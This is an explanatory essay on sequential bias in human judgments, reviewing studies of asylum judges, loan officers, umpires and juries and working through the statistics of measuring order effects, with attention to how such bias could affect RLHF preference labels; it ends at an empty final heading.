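# Does domain expertise make human feedback more or less vulnerable to sequential bias?

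## What sequential bias is and how it is measured

Sequential bias is any shift in a person's judgment of an item that comes from the order of the items rather than from the item itself. It can affect anyone who judges many items in a row, such as asylum claims, loan files or exam papers. It matters for AI because developers train AI systems on large numbers of human judgments, and one person often supplies hundreds of them.

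An annotator is rating a chatbot's answers as acceptable or not. Item 41 in her labeling queue (the ordered list of items that one annotator works through) is a superb explanation of compound interest, and she accepts it. Item 42 is a serviceable answer about train tickets with one vague sentence. She would have overlooked that sentence if item 41 had been bad, but after a superb answer it bothers her, and she rejects item 42. She might instead reject it because she has accepted six answers in a row and feels that a bad one is due. Either way, her label on item 42 partly reflects item 41, and people who read the label later can't tell.

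Annotators have noticed sequential bias in themselves. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three people score texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), and two of the three scored 250 of the texts again four months later. One said afterwards that a run of subjective texts may have led them to look for signs of objectivity, and so to give the next texts more objective scores than if those texts had followed objective ones. This is one person's recollection, and measuring the size of the effect requires statistics.

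### Where these judgments enter AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of model outputs to train the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. A typical label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Some interfaces also let people rate how strong the preference is on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers often reduce the rating to a plain choice before training.

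Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labeling on a person's preferences among the field's open questions. Outside researchers have little data for studying this effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets open to analysis usually don't record what a rater saw earlier, how long the rater had been working or when the rater took breaks. Rater IDs are often missing too, so researchers can't reconstruct the order in which each rater saw the items.

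AI debate is a proposal for supervising systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is correct. Order can affect the verdict both within a debate and across debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that guarded against both effects. Earlier work had found that judges can favor the second speaker when that speaker has already seen the first speaker's argument, so the debaters in this experiment wrote their arguments simultaneously, and the researchers also ran each debate with the positions swapped. Each human participant judged only one debate, so that no earlier debate could influence the verdict.

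Order *within* an item is which argument or answer comes first, such as the speaking order in a debate, while order *between* items includes which debates a judge has already heard. Preference labeling has both. An annotator may favor whichever answer appears first on the screen, and the previous pair may also affect their judgment. Shuffling the position of the two answers stops the first problem from favoring either model, but it doesn't change the order in which the annotator sees the pairs.

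### Three things called expertise

Discussions of expert judges tend to conflate three properties that do not always occur together. *Domain expertise* is knowledge of the subject, such as medicine or law. *Judging experience* is practice at the judging task itself. A cardiologist on her first day of rating chatbot answers has a great deal of domain expertise but no judging experience, while a full-time annotator with three years in the job may have no domain expertise. *Measured accuracy* is how often a person's judgments are right, which researchers can compute only when they have an independent record of the right answer.

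Credentials and years of practice are imperfect guides to accuracy, and they are not interchangeable. Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, asked 481 health professionals whether 30 photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, a softening of the skin from prolonged contact with fluid. Those with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, against 73% for the rest. Those with more than five years of work experience also did better than those with less, 80% against 73%, but years of work made no detectable difference in a regression that controlled for qualification, self-confidence and other traits.

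Reputation may be an even poorer guide. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 life scientists in six workshops to predict how well each colleague would do on factual questions from their field. Predictions were higher for colleagues with more years of experience in every workshop, but they did not correlate significantly with actual accuracy in any of them. The groups were small (13 to 25 people, answering five to ten questions), so the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but probably not a strong one.

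*Signal precision* is how well a judge can tell good from bad on a given item. It depends on the item as much as on the judge. For example, a dermatologist has much higher precision on a textbook rash than on a blurred photograph of one. A judge's measured accuracy is an average over many items.

*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) provides the best field evidence on sequential bias, but the distinction between domain expertise and judging experience affects how to read it. The paper compares more and less experienced asylum judges, for example. Because all of them work with asylum law for a living, the comparison is about judging experience and cannot show how a lawyer would differ from a layperson given the same files.

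### The basic regression

The standard measure of order effects between items is *autocorrelation*, the statistical link between a judge's decision on one item and the same judge's decision on the previous one. Code each decision as 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. The regression that Chen and colleagues used is then, in words:

current decision = b0 + b1 × previous decision + controls + error

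The controls stand for the quality of the current item and the judge's usual approval rate. The coefficient b1 is the change in the probability of approval when the previous decision was an approval instead of a rejection. If b1 is −0.10, a judge is ten percentage points less likely to approve an item after approving the previous one than after rejecting it, with quality held fixed.

If items arrive in random order and decisions depend only on their quality, b1 should be zero. A negative b1 means the judge alternates too much, as Chen and colleagues found among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. A positive b1 means the judge repeats the previous decision too often. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) applied the same regression to paid online annotators, using expert labels to control for quality in most of their datasets. They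 found that b1 was positive for some tasks and negative for others. When the regression controls for the right answer, a nonzero b1 is evidence of mistakes as well as habit.

Items must come in random order because good and bad ones can otherwise cluster. Suppose a queue groups prompts by topic, and the chatbot is good at cooking and bad at tax law. Even an annotator who makes no mistakes will approve a run of cooking answers and then reject a run of tax answers, so b1 will be positive without any bias. Asylum courts have the same problem when a new conflict brings a wave of applicants with strong claims. Chen and colleagues note that most departures from random order are of this kind and push b1 upwards, so such departures can explain a positive estimate more easily than a negative one.

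When cases are not in random order, researchers can still test for sequential bias if they have a good enough measure of each case's quality. Pitchers do not throw at random, for example, but tracking data record the location of every pitch, so researchers can compare umpires' calls on pitches that crossed the plate in the same spot. Preference labels rarely come with such an exact measure of quality.

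### Two traps

Differences between judges push b1 up. Suppose two judges decide every case independently of the one before. One approves 90% of cases, the other approves 10%, and each supplies half the data. An approval in the pooled data most likely came from the lenient judge, whose next decision will most likely be another approval. The chance of an approval is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% after an approval and 18% after a rejection. The regression gives b1 = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, even though neither judge has sequential bias. Real judges can differ about this much. In the New York immigration court, over the same four years, two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10% of their cases while three others granted it in more than 80%.

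The obvious remedy is to give each judge a separate intercept, which economists call a fixed effect. In short sequences this creates the opposite problem and pushes b1 down, because the same few decisions are used to estimate both the judge's average and the link between successive decisions. Suppose an annotator approves five of ten items, and the order of her decisions is random. After an approval, only four of the other nine decisions are approvals, so the next decision is an approval with probability 4/9. After a rejection, the probability is 5/9. The difference, 4/9 − 5/9, gives b1 = −0.11, so she seems to alternate even though the order is random.

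Econometricians call this Nickell bias. For a sequence of T decisions, it is approximately −(1 + b1)/(T − 1), a formula that *Real-time Monitoring of Economic Shocks using Company Websites* (2025) takes from Nickell's original work. If the true b1 is zero, the bias is −0.11 for ten decisions, −0.05 for twenty and −0.01 for a hundred. A bias of −0.05 is as large as some of the effects researchers are looking for.

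Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, give a version of the puzzle that needs no regression. They consider three flips of a fair coin and calculate the share of heads among the flips that come right after a head. Two of the eight possible sequences contain no such flip. In the other six, the share is 0, 0, 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, and the average is 5/12, not 1/2. A researcher who computed this share for each annotator and then averaged across annotators would find apparent alternation even if every annotator's labels were independent flips of a fair coin.

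Chen and colleagues address both problems by controlling for each judge's leniency with averages that leave out the current decision. One is the judge's approval rate over the last few decisions, and another is the rate over all the judge's other decisions. Neither biases b1 towards negative values. However, an average over a few decisions is a rough measure of leniency, so some of the upward bias from the first problem may remain. When they used fixed effects instead, the estimates were slightly more negative, as the theory predicts, but the overall results were similar.

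### From b1 to reversed decisions

A coefficient of −0.10 is hard to picture, so Chen and colleagues convert it into a *reversal rate*, the share of decisions that would have gone the other way without the order effect. Let a be the overall approval rate, and assume that it would be the same without the bias. After a rejection, the judge approves too often, by −b1 × a. After an approval, the judge approves too rarely, by −b1 × (1 − a). Rejections make up a share 1 − a of the previous decisions and approvals a share a. Weighting the two errors accordingly and adding them gives:

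reversal rate = −2 × b1 × a × (1 − a)

With b1 = −0.10 and a = 0.5, the judge approves 55% of items after a rejection and 45% after an approval, where an unbiased judge would approve 50% either way. By the formula, the order of the queue reverses 2 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%, of decisions. At an approval rate of 90%, the same b1 reverses only 1.8%, because a judge who approves nearly everything has few decisions to flip. Comparing b1 between two groups of judges can therefore mislead if their approval rates differ much. The same arithmetic holds for a positive b1, with the sign changed.

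Some reversals turn an error into a correct answer, so Chen and colleagues also derive the net loss of accuracy. For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, a reversal rate of 5% lowers accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points. This calculation assumes that right and wrong decisions are equally easy to reverse. The true loss is smaller if the order effect mostly reverses close calls, where the annotator was nearly guessing anyway.

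### The causes behind the number

The regression gives a single net estimate, b1, which can combine the effects of several causes. Two causes that pull in opposite directions could cancel out, leaving b1 near zero even when order strongly affects the judge. The causes also require different things of an expert, so it helps to consider them separately.

The *gambler's fallacy* is the false belief that a streak in a random sequence makes the opposite outcome more likely next. A judge who holds it expects a bad item after several good ones. In a *contrast effect*, the judge compares each item with the previous one, so an item looks worse after a good one and better after a bad one. Both make b1 negative, and decisions alone cannot separate them, because they differ in whether the judge formed an expectation before seeing the new item or made a comparison after seeing it.

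*Assimilation* is the opposite effect, in which a judgment shifts towards the previous one. In its perceptual form, *serial dependence*, what a person sees now shifts towards what they saw seconds ago.

*Session drift* is a gradual change in a judge's standard or accuracy over a sitting, from fatigue, practice or the mix of items. It affects neighboring decisions alike, so it tends to show up in the regression as a positive b1. Plotting the label rate against position in the queue is a more direct check, and can also show that the change was not gradual. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, two annotators marked items as annoying or not. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose over the queue (from 5.6% to 10.0% on one group of papers), but the whole rise came between two batches labeled on different days,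 and the rate was flat within each batch.

In the *recency effect*, a judge gives more weight to the evidence or argument heard last within a single case. The autocorrelation regression cannot detect this effect because it occurs within one case. To find it, researchers have to present the same arguments in both orders and count how often the verdict changes.

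## Judges, loan officers and umpires who alternate too much

Chen and colleagues ran the autocorrelation regression on three groups of professionals. Asylum judges make real decisions with very high stakes, but no record shows which of their decisions were correct. Loan officers in an experiment reviewed old applications whose outcomes the researchers knew, but their decisions didn't take effect. Baseball umpires made over a million calls that tracking cameras can check, but pitches don't come in random order. All three groups were less likely to make a decision if they had just made the same one. The effect ranged from under one percentage point to more than twenty, depending on who was judging and under what conditions.

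### Asylum judges

US immigration judges decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay in the country. A hearing typically lasts several hours, so judges hear only about two asylum cases a day. The data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 judges in 45 courthouses between 1985 and 2013. The judges granted asylum in 29% of these cases.

The order of cases is close to random because each court assigns incoming cases at random among its judges, and each judge hears them in the order they arrive. A wave of strong claims from a new conflict therefore reaches all of a court's judges at about the same time, and the regression controls for it using the other judges' recent decisions. It also controls for the judge's own last five decisions, the judge's usual grant rate for that nationality and type of case, whether the applicant had a lawyer, family size, and the time of day (in case hunger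 or fatigue matters, as a well-known study of parole judges suggested). Chen and colleagues also checked whether strong and weak cases happened to alternate in the queue, and found that they did not, based on the case features they could observe.

In the full sample, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. The effect is tiny and statistically significant only at the 10% level. By the reversal-rate formula, it corresponds to reversing about 0.2% of decisions.

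The full sample includes many judges who grant or deny asylum to almost everyone from certain countries, and so have few close decisions that order could influence. When Chen and colleagues kept only cases where the judge's usual grant rate for such applicants was between 20% and 80%, the drop was larger, at 1.1 percentage points. It was 1.6 points when the previous case also had to be on the same day. It reached 3.3 points when both cases also had to be of the same type, either "affirmative" (the applicant came forward voluntarily) or "defensive" (the applicant sought asylum after the government had caught them). The 3.3-point drop implies that order reversed 1.6% of decisions.

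The 3.3-point figure that people tend to remember comes from 23,990 decisions, about a sixth of the data. Narrowing a sample step by step until the effect is large is normally suspicious, but these restrictions make sense in advance because a judge who is thinking about streaks should think most about recent and similar cases. Chen and colleagues also tested the cases they had dropped. Judges with extreme grant rates showed almost no alternation, and neither did pairs of cases of different types. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference between same-day and next-day cases was not.

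The result was similar for nationality. Within the narrow sample, the drop was 6.2 points when the previous applicant came from the same country and 2.0 points when the previous applicant came from a different one. On spacing, Chen and colleagues cite a laboratory finding by Gold and Hester that people predicting coin flips commit the gambler's fallacy less after an interruption in which the coin "rests".

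Streaks also affected judges' decisions. Judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two denials. After a denial followed by a grant, they were 3.7 points less likely to grant asylum than after two denials. After a grant followed by a denial, the difference was only 0.8 points and could easily have been chance.

### Loan officers

The loan data come from an experiment that Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper ran in India to study how pay affects the screening of loans. They recruited 188 loan officers from commercial banks, who averaged about ten years of banking experience. In each session, an officer read six real applications for small business loans in random order and approved or rejected each one. The researchers knew the outcome of every application. They counted a loan as good if the bank had made it and the borrower had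 not defaulted, and as bad if the bank had turned it down or the borrower had defaulted.

Judging the loan files was hard. Officers classified about 65% of them correctly, approving 78% of the good loans and 62% of the bad ones. Because about two-thirds of the loans were good, an officer who approved everything would have been right about as often.

The experimenters randomly assigned each session to one of three pay schemes. The table gives the payment for each outcome in rupees, then the percentage-point change in the probability of approval when the officer had approved rather than rejected the previous loan. "Moderate" officers are those who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions under the same scheme.

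| Pay scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Reject a loan | Effect, all officers | Effect, moderate officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 0 | −8.1 | −22.5 |
| Stronger | 20 | 0 | 10 | −0.7 | −5.3 |
| Strongest | 50 | −100 | 0 | +1.0 | −5.3 |

Under flat pay, the order of applications reversed 2.6% of all loan officers' decisions and 9% of moderate officers' decisions. When pay depended on accuracy, the effect for the whole group was indistinguishable from zero. Moderate officers still alternated somewhat, although there were too few of them under the strongest incentive scheme to be sure.

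The 9% figure rests on very little data. Moderate officers made only about a quarter of the 1,332 decisions under flat pay, or roughly 330, so the true effect behind the 22.5-point estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 35 points. Flat pay was also an odd incentive, because officers gave up money each time they rejected a loan. They still rejected 19% of files, perhaps because each would receive a summary of their overall accuracy and worried that their bank might use it to evaluate them.

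Stronger incentives do not seem to have made the officers much better at telling good loans from bad. The correlation between their decisions and the loans' actual performance was 0.29 under flat pay, 0.28 under the stronger scheme and 0.32 under the strongest. The officers did agree more with one another as incentives rose, and they spent an average of 3.7 minutes on each file under the stronger scheme, compared with 2.8 under flat pay.

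Most sessions in the experiment contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so the next file was less likely to be good after a good file (60%) than after a bad one (80%). An officer who judged each file on its merits would therefore alternate slightly without any bias. But officers were so poor at telling the files apart that this accounts for only about half a percentage point. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the true quality of the current loan, the effect under flat pay was still 7.1 points.

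It seems unlikely that officers alternated on purpose after working out the four-to-two split. The experimenters had told them that the files were random draws from a large pool, and officers alternated least when accuracy paid best, which is when they had the most reason to exploit the split.

### Baseball umpires

In baseball, when a batter lets a pitch go by without swinging, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike or a ball. The pitch is a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area over the plate between roughly the batter's knees and chest, and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. The rules define the zone, and only the pitch's location is supposed to affect the call.

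Chen and colleagues analyzed about 1.5 million calls by 127 umpires from the 2008 to 2012 Major League Baseball seasons. Cameras measured where each pitch crossed the plate to within a square centimeter. The regression controls for that location, whether the pitch was truly a strike, its speed and spin, the score, and the batter's count of balls and strikes. Any remaining influence of the previous call is therefore a mistake.

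Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike. The drop was 1.5 points when the two calls came on consecutive pitches, and 2.1 points after two called strikes in a row, compared with two called balls in a row.

These averages combine easy and hard calls, and the effect was much larger on hard ones. Chen and colleagues classed a pitch as ambiguous if it was within 1.5 inches of the edge of the strike zone, and as obvious if it was near the center or at least six inches outside. Umpires called 60% of ambiguous pitches and 99% of obvious ones correctly. A previous called strike lowered the chance of another by 3.5 percentage points on ambiguous pitches and 0.2 points on obvious ones. The effect was about ten to fifteen times larger for ambiguous pitches, depending on whether one looks at a single previous call or a streak.

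An unsure umpire will make more mistakes, but uncertainty alone would not make those mistakes go against the previous call. The pitches don't explain the pattern either, because pitchers were slightly more likely to throw another pitch in the zone after a called strike.

### What experience, education and accuracy changed

The next table gives the results on expertise, in percentage points. Chen and colleagues fitted a curve for loan officers' age, experience and time spent, and the table shows its value at two example points.

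| Who | Comparison | Effect at the lower level | Effect at the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | Up to 8 years on the bench, or more | −4.8 | −1.6 |
| The same asylum judge over time | Up to 8 years on the bench, or more | −5.5 | −1.0 |
| Loan officers | Without or with graduate education | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Loan officers | 5 or 20 years in banking | about −2 | about +1 |
| Loan officers | Age 30 or 50 | about −3 | about +2 |
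| Loan officers | 1 or 4 minutes on the file | −12.7 | −0.8 |
| Umpires | Average accuracy, or one standard deviation above | −1.5 | −1.1 |

In every comparison, there was less alternation at the higher level. The positive numbers for loan officers probably don't mean that experienced or educated officers repeated their previous decisions. Chen and colleagues report that the total for graduates is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the positive values for age and experience come from the upper end of a fitted curve.

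The asylum result is the strongest evidence on judging experience. Comparing judges with one another can't rule out that those who stay in the job for a long time were different from the start, so Chen and colleagues also compared each judge's decisions before and after eight years of experience, the sample median. The reduction in alternation was, if anything, larger. But because judges gain experience as the years pass, any changes in the courts that reduced alternation over the same period could be mistaken for an effect of experience.

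The loan results are harder to interpret. Older officers tend to have more experience, and Chen and colleagues tested each trait in a separate regression, so the results can't show which trait matters. The reductions for education and banking experience are significant only at the 10% level. The result for time spent on each file is statistically much stronger, but officers chose how long to spend. Careful officers may both read slowly and alternate less, even if the extra time isn't what reduces the alternation.

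For umpires, the measure of expertise is accuracy in other games rather than years of service. One standard deviation of extra accuracy reduced the effect of the previous call by about 25%. Some of this reduction is close to automatic, because the regression counts only mistakes and an umpire who made none could not show any effect.

None of these results compares experts with laypeople, because all of the people studied were professionals. Even the least experienced asylum judges were lawyers whom the Attorney General had appointed, often after years in immigration practice, and every loan officer worked for a bank.

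The results also concern decisions rather than beliefs. An experienced judge may expect streaks to end just as a new judge does, but pay more attention to the case in front of her. Chen and colleagues develop this idea in a formal model.

### Explanations other than the gambler's fallacy

Chen and colleagues think that the gambler's fallacy explains their results best, but several other motives could lead someone to alternate.

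**Quotas.** None of the three groups had an official quota, but a judge might privately feel that about a third of applicants should get asylum. If so, her next decision should depend on how many recent cases she granted, not on which ones. The streak results contradict this for judges. When they had granted one of the last two cases, they were less likely to grant the next if the grant was the more recent of the two. Umpires showed the same pattern with called strikes, but loan officers did not. Compared with their decisions after two rejections, loan officers were 3.2 points less likely to approve a loan after a rejection and then an approval, and 6.9 points less likely after an approval and then a rejection. The sample is small, and the gap almost disappears among moderate officers, but the loan data do not help rule out quotas.

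Learning might explain why beginners alternate, since someone unsure how strict to be may adjust after each case. It is a less plausible explanation for these judges, loan officers and umpires, because most of them had years of practice. Umpires also have no reason to adjust, since the rules fix the edges of the strike zone.

Fairness doesn't seem to explain why umpires alternate their calls. Umpires trying to make up for a harsh call would do so mostly after mistakes, but a called strike lowered the chance of another by 1.8 percentage points when the earlier call was correct and by only 0.7 points when it was wrong. The effect was also larger after obvious pitches, when the umpire had nothing to make up for, than after ambiguous ones.

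A judge who understands chance might still avoid streaks because other people would find them suspicious. This can't explain the loan results, since officers knew that nobody would see the order of their decisions, but it could still influence judges and umpires. Umpires alternated slightly more at the moments that mattered most to the outcome of the game, and there is weak evidence that they also did so in front of the largest crowds. So high stakes don't always reduce the effect the way paying loan officers for accuracy did.

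Chen and colleagues admit they can't rule out a rival explanation, contrast effects. If a judge compares each case with the last, a very strong case should hurt the next applicant more than a case that only just succeeded. To test this, the researchers added a measure of the previous case's quality to the regression. Neither asylum judges nor loan officers reacted reliably to that quality once the regression controlled for the previous decision, which favors a simple version of the gambler's fallacy.

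But the test is weak. For asylum cases, quality was only a prediction from recorded features, and the judge's actual decision may be a better guide to how strong the case seemed to the judge. Some versions of the gambler's fallacy, like contrast effects, predict a stronger reaction to a clearer previous case. Umpires did react more after obvious pitches, which fits contrast effects at least as well as the gambler's fallacy.

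The economist Matthew Rabin's model of the gambler's fallacy, which Chen and colleagues build on, may be incomplete even for coin flips. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) tests it on more than 21,000 strings of eight coin flips that people made up. The model predicted the last flip slightly better than guessing, because people alternated too often, but it achieved only about 10% of the improvement that was possible from knowing the earlier flips.

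### Later and separate evidence on umpires

Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analyzed over a million calls from the 2009 to 2011 seasons, which overlap with the data of Chen and colleagues. They used a different method and focused on borderline pitches, those that a given umpire would call a strike half the time in a neutral situation. The chance of a strike on these pitches fell by 17 percentage points if the previous pitch to the batter was a called strike, but barely changed if it was a called ball.

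Seventeen points is far more than the 3.5 points that Chen and colleagues found on ambiguous pitches. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of pitches. A pitch within 1.5 inches of the official edge can still be an easy call for an umpire whose own zone is slightly wider or narrower. Chen and colleagues also controlled for every combination of balls and strikes, while Green and Daniels controlled only for three balls and for two strikes. A batter who has just taken a called strike always has at least one strike, whereas many of the neutral pitches were the first to a new batter. Some of the 17 points may therefore be due to the count.

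The gambler's fallacy does not easily explain the lopsided pattern. Someone who thinks streaks must end should expect a strike after a ball as well as a ball after a strike. The expectation should be weaker after a ball, because balls are more common, but it should still be there. A specific reluctance to call two strikes in a row would fit these data better.

The count also had large effects. Umpires called borderline pitches strikes 31% of the time when the batter had two strikes and 58% of the time when he had three balls, so they tended to avoid the call that would end his turn. Green and Daniels originally treated this as bias but later took a more favorable view. *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires* (2017), a blog post, quotes their conclusion that umpires have accurate expectations about each situation and combine them with what they see roughly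 as probability theory recommends.

Green explained the reasoning in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. If a batter doesn't swing at a pitch that looks close, he may have seen that it was outside. An umpire who takes this into account will be right more often, even though under the rules he should consider only the pitch's location.

The same reasoning probably doesn't excuse the effect of the previous call. Pitchers are slightly more likely to throw a strike after a called strike, so an umpire with accurate expectations would lean towards calling another strike, but umpires lean towards calling a ball.

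Umpires' accuracy reached a record 92.83% in 2025, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, compared with about 87% in the sample of Chen and colleagues. If more accurate umpires alternate less, the effect may have shrunk. But *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls* (Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone, 2024) gives reason to doubt this. It covers three million calls from 2008 to 2015, when the league monitored umpires, trained them and rewarded accuracy. The umpires became more consistent and their strike zones moved closer to the official one, yet their bias towards the home team's pitchers stayed about the same. Some effects of the count shrank moderately and others did not change. The study did not measure the effect of the previous call, but it shows that professionals can get better at a task for years while keeping a bias they have not been trained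 to drop.

In 2026 Major League Baseball began giving umpires a kind of feedback that few expert judges receive. The umpire still makes every call, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge it immediately. A tracking system then shows everyone in the stadium where the pitch went and overturns the call if it was wrong. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,447 challenges from the first season, of which 54% succeeded.

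After an overturned call, umpires shifted their later calls near the same edge of the zone, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. Their calls also still varied with the count. Lee and colleagues studied overturned calls, the count and players' decisions to challenge, so their results don't show whether umpires still lean against their own previous call. A correction is also, in a sense, a new source of sequential bias, because one disputed pitch changes how the umpire calls later ones. That change may be an improvement if the umpire's zone was wrong, but an overcorrection if the overturned call was a one-off slip.

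### Lay juries

Laypeople rarely decide serious cases in sequence, since most modern juries hear only one. In eighteenth-century London, though, one jury would hear dozens. *Path dependency in jury decision making* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) covers more than 27,000 verdicts that over 900 juries reached between 1751 and 1808 at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Each jury heard 42 trials on average, and almost everyone it convicted faced execution or transportation to a penal colony.

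Unlike the asylum judges, these juries tended to repeat the previous verdict, a pattern called assimilation. They convicted 69% of defendants whose trial followed a conviction and 59% of those whose trial followed an acquittal. After controls for the offense and other recorded features of the case, a guilty verdict still raised the chance of another by 6.7% to 14.1%, depending on the method. As with the asylum judges, the effect came mainly from the most recent case and from pairs of similar cases. Bindler and Hjalmarsson suggest that jurors were trying to be consistent, or that a disturbing case affected their mood during the next one.

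The journal version, *Path Dependency in Jury Decision Making* (2019), gives each jury its own intercept, which rules out that the result only reflects a mix of harsh and lenient juries. These intercepts also tend to lower the estimate by two or three points in sequences of this length, so they can't have created the positive result.

A greater worry is that nobody recorded how strong the evidence was in each trial. Bindler and Hjalmarsson found that, for the vast majority of juries, the type of offense, the defendant's sex and the availability of the death penalty followed no pattern in the order of trials. But if the court tended to group strong cases together, consecutive verdicts would tend to match even if the juries were unbiased.

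The juries differed from asylum judges in much more than legal training, so comparing them doesn't establish that experts alternate while laypeople repeat themselves. Twelve jurors had to agree on each verdict, and someone who has just argued for a conviction in front of eleven others may feel bound to argue the same way an hour later. An asylum judge doesn't need a group's agreement, hears about two cases a day and applies entirely different law. Any of these differences could change the direction of the effect.

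The records allow one comparison among laypeople, because many jurors served more than once and a typical jury had at least one returning member. Juries with more experienced members showed the same tendency to repeat the previous verdict. By contrast, asylum judges alternated about two-thirds less with experience, but they had far more practice. A returning juror had sat through perhaps 42 earlier trials, and an asylum judge hears that many cases in about a month.

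## Why knowledge can shrink the bias without correcting the false belief

Asylum judges may have kept expecting streaks to end even as experience made them alternate less between granting and denying asylum. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues model a judge whose false belief about streaks never changes but whose bias can still shrink almost to nothing.

### The urn model

The model builds on Rabin's account of the gambler's fallacy. Rabin supposes that people watching a random sequence reason as if someone were drawing balls from a small urn without putting them back. If the urn starts with five black and five white balls, drawing a black one leaves four black and five white, so white seems more likely next. The smaller the imagined urn, the stronger the fallacy. Someone who imagines an infinitely large urn reasons correctly, because removing one ball doesn't change the odds.

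Chen and colleagues replace the balls with cases, some of which deserve approval. Before opening a file, the judge estimates the chance that the case deserves approval. This estimate, her *prior*, depends on her previous decision. The file then gives her a noisy signal about the case. She combines the prior and the signal, and approves the case if the resulting probability is high enough. An unbiased judge does the same, except that her prior is always the overall share of cases that deserve approval.

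Two simplifying assumptions complete the model. The judge mentally refills the urn after every third case, and she takes her own earlier decisions to have been correct. Four predictions follow:

1. Decisions alternate too much unless the signal is perfect.
2. Judges who approve about half of their cases alternate more than judges who approve nearly all or nearly none.
3. The effect is stronger after two identical decisions in a row.
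4. The effect is stronger when the signal about the current case is less informative.

The third prediction also assumes that the judge doesn't know whether she is on the first, second or third draw and treats each as equally likely. If the urn holds ten cases, half of them good, her prior is 44% after two approvals, 48% after a rejection and then an approval, 52% after an approval and then a rejection, and 56% after two rejections. Asylum judges' grant rates followed the same order.

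The fourth prediction matters most for experts, because knowing a subject well should make the signal more informative. It also fits the behavior of the umpires, who alternated their calls far more on ambiguous pitches than on obvious ones.

### A worked example

Because the signal in the appendix is either yes or no, the effect is nearly all or nothing. Suppose the judge always reasons as if she were on the second draw from an urn of ten, and approves whenever a case seems more likely good than bad. If her signal is right more than about 56% of the time, she always follows it and shows no bias. Otherwise, she ignores it and alternates between approving and rejecting.

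Real impressions come in degrees, so this example uses a graded signal, with invented numbers. Half the items in an annotator's queue are good, and she imagines drawing them from an urn of ten, so her prior that the next item is good is 4/9 after an approval and 5/9 after a rejection. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that an item is good divided by the chance that it is bad, so an even chance has log-odds of zero. In log-odds, her prior is ln(4/5) = −0.223 after an approval and +0.223 after a rejection.

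She then reads the item and forms an impression, x. Impressions average d/2 for good items and −d/2 for bad ones, and in both cases they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Her signal precision is d, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An impression of x adds d × x to the log-odds under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She approves if the total is above zero, so x must exceed 0.223/d after an approval but only −0.223/d after a rejection. Without the false belief, x would have to exceed zero in both cases.

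| Signal precision (d) | Accuracy without the false belief | Approves after an approval | Approves after a rejection | b1 | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 42.2% | 57.8% | −0.156 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 84% | 47.3% | 52.7% | −0.054 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 93% | 49.0% | 51.0% | −0.019 | 1.0% |

The annotator's false belief is the same in every row, but b1 is eight times larger in the first row than in the last. This happens for two reasons. A more precise impression carries more weight against the prior, so the bar moves less. Fewer items also leave an impression close to the bar, where a small move can change the decision. Both reasons appear in an approximate formula, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve:

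b1 ≈ −2 × (0.223/d) × φ(d/2)

An urn of ten is probably too small to describe professionals. Umpires were right on 60% of ambiguous pitches, which corresponds to a d of about 0.5. At that precision, an urn of ten gives a b1 of −0.33, roughly ten times what umpires showed, and matching them would take an urn of about 90. But changing the urn's size scales every b1 by about the same factor, so the comparison between rows still holds.

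Raising d from 1 to 2 cuts b1 by about two-thirds. Experienced asylum judges also alternated about two-thirds less than less experienced ones. The model can therefore account for the whole effect of experience even if judges' beliefs about streaks don't change. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no record of which asylum decisions were correct.

The bias lowers the annotator's accuracy very little, even at d = 1, where she is right 68.7% of the time instead of 69.1%. This drop is far smaller than the 3.5 percentage points that Chen and colleagues' conversion would give, because in the model the order of the queue reverses only close calls.

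### Confidence without skill

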